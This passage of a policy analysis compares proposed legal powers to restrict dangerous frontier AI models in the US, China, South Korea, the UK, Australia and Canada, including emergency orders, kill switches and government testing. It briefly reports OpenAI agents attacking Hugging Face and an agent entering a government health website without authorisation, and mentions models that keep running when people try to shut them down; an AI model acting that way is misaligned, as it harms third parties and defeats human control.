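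Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A wilful violation could also mean a fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison.

Section 8 would be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid this rule by giving another reason for the restriction. The Commerce Department based its June letter on possible use by foreign military intelligence, so the bill might not have stopped the letter. An agency using an older power might also have more freedom if it described a risk as serious but not yet imminent.

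### Thresholds that can only go up

The hypothetical model from earlier sections was trained with 6×10^24 operations, 6% of the bill's compute threshold, so the Secretary couldn't issue an emergency order against it even if the outside tester is right that it exceeds the developer's cyber threshold.

The Under Secretary couldn't solve this problem by regulation. Section 3(f) allows the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not to lower them. Yet the same section requires the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If they made a model trained with 6×10^24 operations dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The European Commission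 can raise or lower its computation threshold.

Other federal powers would still apply to the model, because the bill's exclusivity rule protects only frontier models. For example, the Commerce Department could try sending another export letter.

Suppose instead that a very large developer had trained the model with 2×10^26 operations, and that the outside tester was its licensed verifier. A finding that the model exceeded the developer's cyber threshold would require a referral only if the verifier also concluded that the safeguards were inadequate and that a catastrophic risk was present or impending. The Secretary could then suspend the model within days or limit its cyber functions to vetted users.

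### Asking a judge first

Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let only the Commerce Department seek to block a model, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend one.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to show that harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act was foreseeable in the near term. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that someone outside the administration would examine the evidence before the model went offline.

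That needn't slow the process, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But a judge might have to choose between two sets of cyber experts over a weekend, with little technical help. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in this design, because it lost two models to an order that no judge had seen.

Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused damage on this scale. This suggests that the government would seldom use the power, but the standard is not necessarily impossible to meet, because the department would have to prove a risk, not that a disaster had already happened.

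Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline on 30 November. It would let the government block models that independent testing finds unsafe, and would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Mandatory thresholds would give officials standards to enforce before a catastrophe became imminent. The proposal is still at an early stage, and the thresholds' effect would depend heavily on who set them.

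### A kill switch after an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connected the AI Kill Switch Act to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The bill would require companies to keep a working way to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

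The bill might not have covered the incident that inspired it. It applies only to incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran may have wanted to avoid discouraging tests for dangerous capabilities, but those tests can now damage other companies.

The coverage rules could create another gap. The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and a company offering it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A newly released model would have no earnings from the previous year, so it might fall outside the bill when people know least about its dangers, unless the department treated it as an update to an older system. Training the hypothetical model would probably cost too little for the bill to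 cover it anyway.

### Government tests before release

The American AI Security Act would give officials a say before any incident. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing or substantially modifying them. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

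The review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

This could give the NSA more influence over ordinary releases than the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce, because the NSA wouldn't have to find an imminent catastrophe. If it thought a developer had underrated a model's cyber ability, it could recommend safeguards that matched its own view, and the developer would have to accept them or delay the release. The review would be a compulsory version of the voluntary one that President Trump set up in June. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models, so the hypothetical model might qualify if the department didn't rely on training computation.

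Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory testing earlier, in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide information on request, including a model's code and weights. Those that didn't comply would be barred from releasing the system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

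But the Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires developers to participate in testing without setting a standard their models must meet. If the department's testers found a model far more dangerous than its developer thought, that finding alone wouldn't block the release. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, which could include licensing.

### Who would define a dangerous capability?

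Most of these bills would let officials restrict a model without defining in advance which capabilities would justify the restriction. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, however, the Commerce Department would decide which models meet stated capability thresholds and designate them for incident reporting. That would come very close to replacing the developer's determination, but the designation isn't an order to stop releasing the model.

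*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modelled on the scales for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Federal scientific, defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards required at each. If independent examiners could place a model on this scale against the developer's wishes, the government would have a general power to overrule developers' capability findings. The levels would still be hard to define, for the same reasons OpenAI had trouble setting its biological thresholds.

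Some proposals would restrict whole categories of AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Someone would still have to decide whether a given model had these abilities, and the ban would greatly raise the stakes of any dispute over that decision.

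Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still a framework without a bill, would require federal approval before companies release high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) adds that companies would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities. The FRONTIER Act would instead put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that a model was dangerous.

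The main proposals compare as follows. Developers can normally challenge final agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless a statute provides otherwise.

| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Effect | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Suspends or restricts development, release or internal use | Up to 45 days | Hearing within the department; only constitutional claims in court before a final order |
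| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Same | 90 days, renewable | Federal district court in DC, then the DC Circuit |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Blocks release or use | Set by the court | A judge decides before the model is blocked |
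| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Slows or shuts down the system | No fixed limit reported | No special procedure reported |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities | Release generally depends on following recommendations | 30-day review, plus up to 30 more | No special procedure reported |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Whether the developer takes part in testing | No release without taking part | Until the developer complies | Ordinary review of agency decisions |

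### Does "imminent" mean too late?

An emergency power may be of little use if officials have to wait until a catastrophe is close. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an order can't recall the copies. Attackers could also act within hours of getting access. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that current proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe but don't define what evidence should trigger action.

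The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent catastrophic risk" more broadly than the word "imminent" suggests. The definition covers any "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the chance has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A model that could give a terrorist serious help with a biological weapon might therefore qualify as soon as someone outside the company could use it.

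A developer would answer that this makes the word "imminent" meaningless. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" even though Congress had defined the term. It refused to apply the law to a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a neighbour's door. A court might similarly read "imminent" to require some near-term danger. Congress could avoid the argument by specifying how soon the harm must be likely to occur, or by dropping the word.

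The bill would also let the Secretary act during development or internal use, before a public release. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, so officials wouldn't depend entirely on verifiers. But a model can improve a lot in three months, and the summary would cover only risks the developer has noticed.

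Safety thresholds that apply before release would let officials act sooner, but they would also block some models that would never have hurt anyone. The case for acting early is strongest for open-weight models, because a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, can't be reversed.

### How much discretion to give the executive

Emergency orders are meant to protect the public from dangerous models, but the Secretary of Commerce could also use one to punish a company that had annoyed the president. The Secretary would choose the Under Secretary and the hearing officer, and could issue an order without the Under Secretary's agreement. This concern is more than theoretical because the June order against Anthropic came during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

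The FRONTIER Act has several protections that were missing in June. The Secretary must give a basis for each order and state what would end it. Congress must receive a copy within three days. The Secretary must also publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and respond within 14 days when a developer asks to have an order lifted.

These protections would probably deter a careless or openly political order. They would be less effective against a Secretary who could assemble plausible evidence and needed the model offline for only a few weeks. Letting a judge review provisional orders quickly would fix the worst of this weakness, and the Secretary would not have to wait for permission before acting, as Anthropic's draft requires.

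A Secretary who wants to protect the industry can also ignore a verifier's referral, and the bill gives nobody a clear way to force a decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. An employee might use the confidential process for members of the public to report safety incidents, but the bill wouldn't protect the employee from retaliation.

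### Would federal law displace the states?

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. In its original summary, Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A developer could also use the clause to challenge future state laws that required outside verification of its capability findings.

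Earlier, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July bill lists specific subjects but has no end date, so its preemption would be permanent unless Congress changed it.

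The preemption clause could also leave a gap in enforcement, because it would take effect immediately while large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish and comply with a federal framework. If courts read "new" to include the duties in existing state laws, nobody could enforce those duties in the meantime.

The clause might also stop a state from requiring incident reports about the smaller, hypothetical model, even though the federal law wouldn't cover that model. This is because the clause refers to "an AI model", not just a frontier model. For transparency and audits, a state could argue that the clause applies only to catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks from frontier models.

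Industry groups want one national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a December panel that inconsistent requirements could impose heavy costs, especially on smaller businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also worried about states defining AI products differently. The argument about small businesses is weaker for laws that apply only above 10^26 operations, and the three existing state laws already share most of their definitions.

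In return, state attorneys general could enforce the federal law. But states couldn't experiment with stricter thresholds or mandatory government tests.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed making preemption a floor, meaning the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. For example, California usually allows 15 days for an incident report, while the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours. But California also protects whistleblowers, so a judge would have to decide whether to compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole.

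Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

### After the November elections

Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues, but President Trump can still veto a bill. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. If every Democrat agreed, they would need four Senate Republicans to pass an ordinary bill, and 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House to override a veto.

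The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, an original sponsor, had pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models. The bill is not known to have received that vote.

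Trahan is now rewriting the July bill, possibly without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that he hadn't agreed to the changes, which include new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. By late November, Trahan had released a summary of the new version but not its text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's emergency powers may therefore change before she reintroduces it.

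Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the session ends. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu will join the Democratic leadership in January, which should give him more influence over a new version. Wiblin thinks that kill switches and mandatory incident reporting might attract enough support from both parties to survive a veto.

The American AI Security Act went to two House committees. Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, it will lapse on 3 January unless it becomes law first.

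Drafts and outlines don't lapse, because nobody has introduced them. These include Anthropic's AEGIS Act and a Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. The Senate draft may still be harder to advance in January, when Republicans lose control of the Senate's agenda and committees.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are preparing another bill for the new Congress, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and minimum federal standards that would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a separate proposal on testing AI models, which Crowell & Moring describes as a process led by the government's standards institute.

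## China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and other countries

China's internet regulator can keep a public chatbot off the market, but it mostly tests what the chatbot writes. South Korea's science minister can order a company to correct a breach of the safety duties that apply to the largest models. The United Kingdom has a government body that tests models, but no law lets it act on the results. Australia has promised legislation but has not published a draft.

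As of early December 2026, the four countries compare as follows:

| | Who classifies the model? | Can an authority change the classification? | Can it stop the model? | Does dangerous capability matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The provider, based on whether its public service can influence opinion | In practice, yes | Yes, if it is a public service | Only indirectly |
| South Korea | The company that develops or offers it | Yes, at the company's request or by enforcing the law | The minister can order a company to stop or correct a breach | Risk is one of three conditions for the largest models |
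| United Kingdom | Nobody | There is no legal class to change | No general power before release | Officials test for it, but the result has no legal effect |
| Australia (planned) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The plan covers the most capable models |

### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and six other central regulators issued rules for generative AI on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The rules cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

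Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore use a very dangerous model internally without coming under these rules. It is less clear whether the rules cover publishing a model's weights, because a downloadable file isn't obviously a service. But anyone in China who built a public chatbot on those weights would have to comply.

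Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if its service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider first judges whether the requirement applies. The wording is broad enough to cover almost any popular chatbot, so a provider that claimed an exemption would probably be unsuccessful.

The process usually has three steps:

1. The provider assesses its own service, or hires someone to do it, and writes a report.
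2. The CAC's provincial office reviews the report and may test the service itself.
3. The CAC's national office decides whether to add the service to its public list. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024.

The Interim Measures don't expressly create a licence, but in practice the CAC can refuse a release by not completing the filing, because a provider can't safely launch a service that isn't on the list. A company that builds an application on a listed model generally goes through a lighter local registration.

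Regulators also have powers after launch. Under Article 19, a provider must cooperate with inspections, explain its training data and algorithm, and provide the necessary technical support. For breaches that other laws don't cover, Article 21 lets regulators issue a warning or order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the breach is serious, regulators can suspend the service. Article 20 lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

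A provider could challenge a suspension under China's Administrative Litigation Law, but no AI developer is known to have done so. A company that will need the CAC's approval for its next release has a good reason not to sue.

### What China's tests measure

Providers base the security assessment on the national standard that CSET translated into English as *Cybersecurity Technology*. According to the translators, the standard derives from a technical document that a national standards committee published in February 2024.

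That document lists 31 risks, almost all about content. They include undermining state power, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and violations of privacy. A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. For the main manual test, the provider puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for biased remarks or misleading advertising. It would be a poor standard for weapons, because a model that gave working instructions for a nerve agent one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

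Refusals also count differently here than in OpenAI's biological tests of Astra, because refusing a prohibited question is the correct answer. A model with excellent safeguards could pass easily even if it could design a weapon without them.

The February 2024 document urged providers to be careful with models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to watch for models that might help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for these abilities. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, also discusses loss of control and weapons knowledge, but it is guidance and creates no power to block a model.

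The rules still give regulators some way to act on a dangerous capability. Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and the CAC could treat a chatbot's instructions for carrying out an attack as a breach. It wouldn't need to decide how capable the model was, because the breach would be the content itself.

Article 17 has no compute threshold, so the hypothetical model trained with 6×10^24 operations would not be exempt because of its size. If its developer wanted to offer it to the Chinese public, the CAC could refuse or delay the filing regardless of what the developer and the outside tester thought about its cyber abilities. The tester's result might worry officials, but the developer could pass every content test without resolving the dispute over those abilities.

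### South Korea's two classes

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies to companies abroad, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes the Act as the world's first fully implemented "horizontal" AI law (one covering all sectors). Park thinks it began as an imitation of the EU's approach, and the resemblance helps explain why it has separate classes for sensitive uses and very large models.

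The law classes sensitive uses as high-impact AI. The areas listed in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, include public services, the assessment of schoolchildren, energy, medical devices, recruitment and loans. The government can add areas by decree if they significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights.

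A company must review in advance whether its product is high-impact. If unsure, the company can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm whether it is, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The draft enforcement decree of November 2025 gave the government 30 days to reply. Officials would consider the area of use, the severity of the risk and the possible effect on fundamental rights, according to The Asia Business Daily.

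The minister can therefore tell a company that its own review was wrong, but this procedure starts only when the company asks. A company that expected an unwelcome answer could choose not to ask. The minister would then have to use the enforcement powers to contradict it, and these are available when a breach is suspected or someone complains. To order the company to meet the high-impact duties, the minister would have to decide that its product was high-impact.

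As with the EU's high-risk systems, that would be a finding about how people use the product. A hospital's scheduling tool might be high-impact even if it had no dangerous abilities, and a model with expert hacking skills might not be if nobody used it in a listed area.

### The Korean compute threshold

The class for very large models comes closer to the question of dangerous capability. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* calls it "high-performance AI". A system belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

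- its training used at least the amount of computation set by decree, which is 10^26 operations;
- it uses cutting-edge technology;
- its level of risk could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights.

The company must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also send the results to the ministry. A large foreign company without an office in South Korea sends them through a domestic agent, according to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm.

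The system has to meet all three conditions, so the minister can't add a smaller model to the class based on its capabilities, whereas the European Commission can. South Korea's threshold is also ten times the EU's.

A company above the threshold can still argue that its model is behind the state of the art or not very risky. The confirmation procedure is for high-impact AI, so the company would make this judgment itself, at least at first. The minister could reject it by opening an investigation into whether the company had neglected its safety duties.

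Suppose a company trains a model with 2×10^26 operations and tells the ministry that the model's cyber risk is low, but an outside tester finds that it can attack well-defended systems. The minister could demand documents, inspect the company's premises and examine how it tested the model. The minister could order the company to correct the breach if the tests were careless, but would have a harder case if they were reasonable, because the Act requires the company to assess and reduce risks and doesn't limit the model's cyber capabilities.

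DLA Piper describes the minister's powers as including "suspension or corrective orders". Under Article 40 of the Act, these orders target a breach. The minister might argue that the only way to end a serious breach is to take the model offline until the company has adequate safeguards. But a company that had met its duties could reply that there was no breach, even if its model was still dangerous. It could also ask a Korean administrative court to cancel the order.

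The maximum administrative fine for disobeying is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. A large developer would probably worry more about its reputation and its relationship with the government than about the fine.

Neither class would cover the hypothetical model on the basis of its cyber abilities. It was trained with 6% of the computation required to count as high-performance AI. If a Korean bank used it to screen loans, the product could count as high-impact, but the dispute over hacking would be irrelevant to that classification.

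### The UK's testing by agreement

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test frontier models and study how to make them safer. Developers give it access voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that this doesn't guarantee access before release or any action "when public and company safety assessments differ". A developer can release a model even if AISI disagrees with its assessment in detail and on good evidence.

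Other British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block ones that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 with responsibilities that touch on AI, but none is dedicated to it. Some can act after a release. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to block an online service that seriously breaches the Online Safety Act. But that law covers only certain kinds of service and content, so a model's ability to attack a computer network wouldn't by itself be a breach.

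The institute's access proved fragile in September 2026. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* relays a Politico report, based on two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* goes further, stating that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States. Whichever account is right, AISI confirmed in a letter that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

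The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He attributed this to weeks of work with the US government and the companies. So a foreign government was apparently able to interrupt the UK's main source of evidence, and the UK regained access to it through persuasion.

A legal right of access would strengthen AISI's position, though perhaps less than hoped. A developer could respond by not offering the model in the UK. The US government could also use export controls to stop an American company from handing over a model, as it did with Anthropic's foreign customers in June. The UK would then have to choose between excluding the model and accepting it untested.

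### Proposals for a British regulator

Two parliamentary committees have called for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, recommended an AI Bill and a new regulator. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, write that the regulator could test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones, but they doubt that a single body could understand every industry that uses AI. That doubt is reasonable for recruitment software or medical tools, but less so for frontier models, because a specialist body could test for the same dangerous abilities whichever industry used the model.

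The human rights committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. It also recommended banning the development of very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The government's reply was due by 14 November. The government had made no commitments by that date, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

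Companies told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that the companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could:

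- require independent verification of a developer's safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit deployment;
- suspend a service whose risks the developer can't control.

A clear cyber threshold set by ministers would give the UK something close to an override. The regulator could find that a model was above the public threshold and prohibit its release, even if the developer's own framework placed it lower. AISI would also have a standard to compare its results with, which it lacks now. But the committee hasn't worked out how to write such a threshold, and it lists the missing definitions of harms and acceptable risks as the first of ten gaps in the UK's safeguards.

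Keeping AISI separate from the regulator may make developers more willing to share early models and embarrassing results, because AISI couldn't punish them. But if the regulator routinely relied on AISI's evidence, developers would soon realise that a bad AISI result could lead to an order from the regulator. Parliament would have to decide whether AISI could withhold any results from the regulator.

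The regulator would also have limited power over foreign developers. The committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could stop such a company from offering a model in the UK, but would have little power to pause a training run in Texas. It would have more influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

Narayan (2026) promised in his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control, but he announced no power to stop such releases. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

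The nearest thing to legislation in the UK is a set of planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. The government wants the amendments to help it identify, report and review serious AI incidents and near misses. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an incident, not to AI companies. A hospital attacked by an AI agent would then have to report the attack, but the agent's developer might not.

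Prime Minister Andy Burnham went a little further on 30 November by announcing a government committee on AI, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which cites Politico. AISI had written to warn him that there was no reliable evidence that existing methods could control substantially more powerful systems. Burnham wants independent verification of how developers manage risks to be one of four principles for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies.

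These are statements of intent, and as of early December the government is not known to have introduced a bill on frontier AI. A private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, was before Parliament, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

For now, a British official who heard about the dispute over the hypothetical model could ask its developer to let AISI test it. If the developer declined, or AISI agreed with the outside tester, the official would have no specific legal power to act. Under the Business Committee's proposal, that power would depend on whether the model exceeded the ministers' threshold, which it might do despite its modest training computation.

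### Australia's planned regime

Australia has moved from voluntary cooperation towards law faster than the UK, after an OpenAI agent entered a government health website without authorisation. On 10 November 2026, the government published recommendations from a review of the incident and announced mandatory protections for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties".

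Companies would have to manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation of their models. The Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government described frontier AI as the most sophisticated and capable current models, but hasn't decided which models or companies the term covers.

The announcement is much clearer about access than about what happens afterwards. Without a draft law, it is unclear whether the regulator could order a pause, impose a fine or only ask for an explanation if an independent evaluator placed a model above the developer's threshold.

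According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee has since issued a final report that makes 46 recommendations and envisages evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Companies that train their models overseas could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. That would be practical, since none of the best-known frontier developers is Australian, but it would make the Australian regulator depend on tests done elsewhere. The UK's experience in September suggests that such access can be lost at short notice.

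The committee also recommends barring regulators from using certain compulsory incident disclosures to impose penalties. Companies might then report problems more honestly. But if a disclosure showed that a developer had badly underrated its model, the regulator would need other evidence to penalize the developer.

The report's proposed licences are for data centres and similar infrastructure, and cover issues such as power, water and location. The proposal wouldn't require developers to get a licence for a dangerous model. None of the recommendations changes the law by itself.

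### Canada's proposed international board

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, would have let a minister order a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

The current government has put more effort into an international body. In September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would check before release that models were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

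Carney's template is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. It cannot compel banks or countries to act, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. An AI board built the same way could publish a finding that a developer had rated its model's capabilities too low, but a national authority would have to turn that finding into an order.

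The Financial Stability Board still has influence through national regulators. Each year, it publishes a list of the world's most systemically important banks, and national regulators require those banks to hold extra capital. An AI board could similarly publish a list of models above a common capability threshold, and governments could pass laws imposing duties on the developers of listed models. A developer would then face consequences from a classification it hadn't made, even though the board couldn't enforce anything itself. Canada hasn't published a plan this specific, and the arrangement would work only if the countries where developers are based took part.

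Twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, similarly proposed in a joint statement on 22 September to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

Before the meeting could take place, someone would have to decide that a threshold had been crossed. If the institution relied on developers' announcements, a company could avoid the meeting by finding that its model had not crossed the threshold. Independent evaluators working for the institution would solve this problem, but they would need access to the leading models, most of which belong to companies in the United States and China. Even if the finding were agreed, it would only lead to talks between governments.

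On the day of the joint statement, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU has kept pursuing global rules through the G7, G20 and UN, and hoped the November elections would make an agreement more likely. The civil society letter urging the EU to use its enforcement powers also asked it to support Canada's board.

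On 3 December, days after an apparent cyberattack on Canadian government systems, Solomon called the need for the board "more urgent". When reporters asked whether countries had agreed to create it, he answered only, "We're working with our allies," according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

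## Who can declare artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. As of early December 2026, no public authority in the EU, the United States, China, South Korea or the United Kingdom appears to have the power to declare that a model has reached it. The label has mattered legally in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which for a time let a private panel reject a claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Elon Musk also asked the courts to find that an OpenAI model was AGI, but no judge ruled on this.

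### Why general ability is legally different

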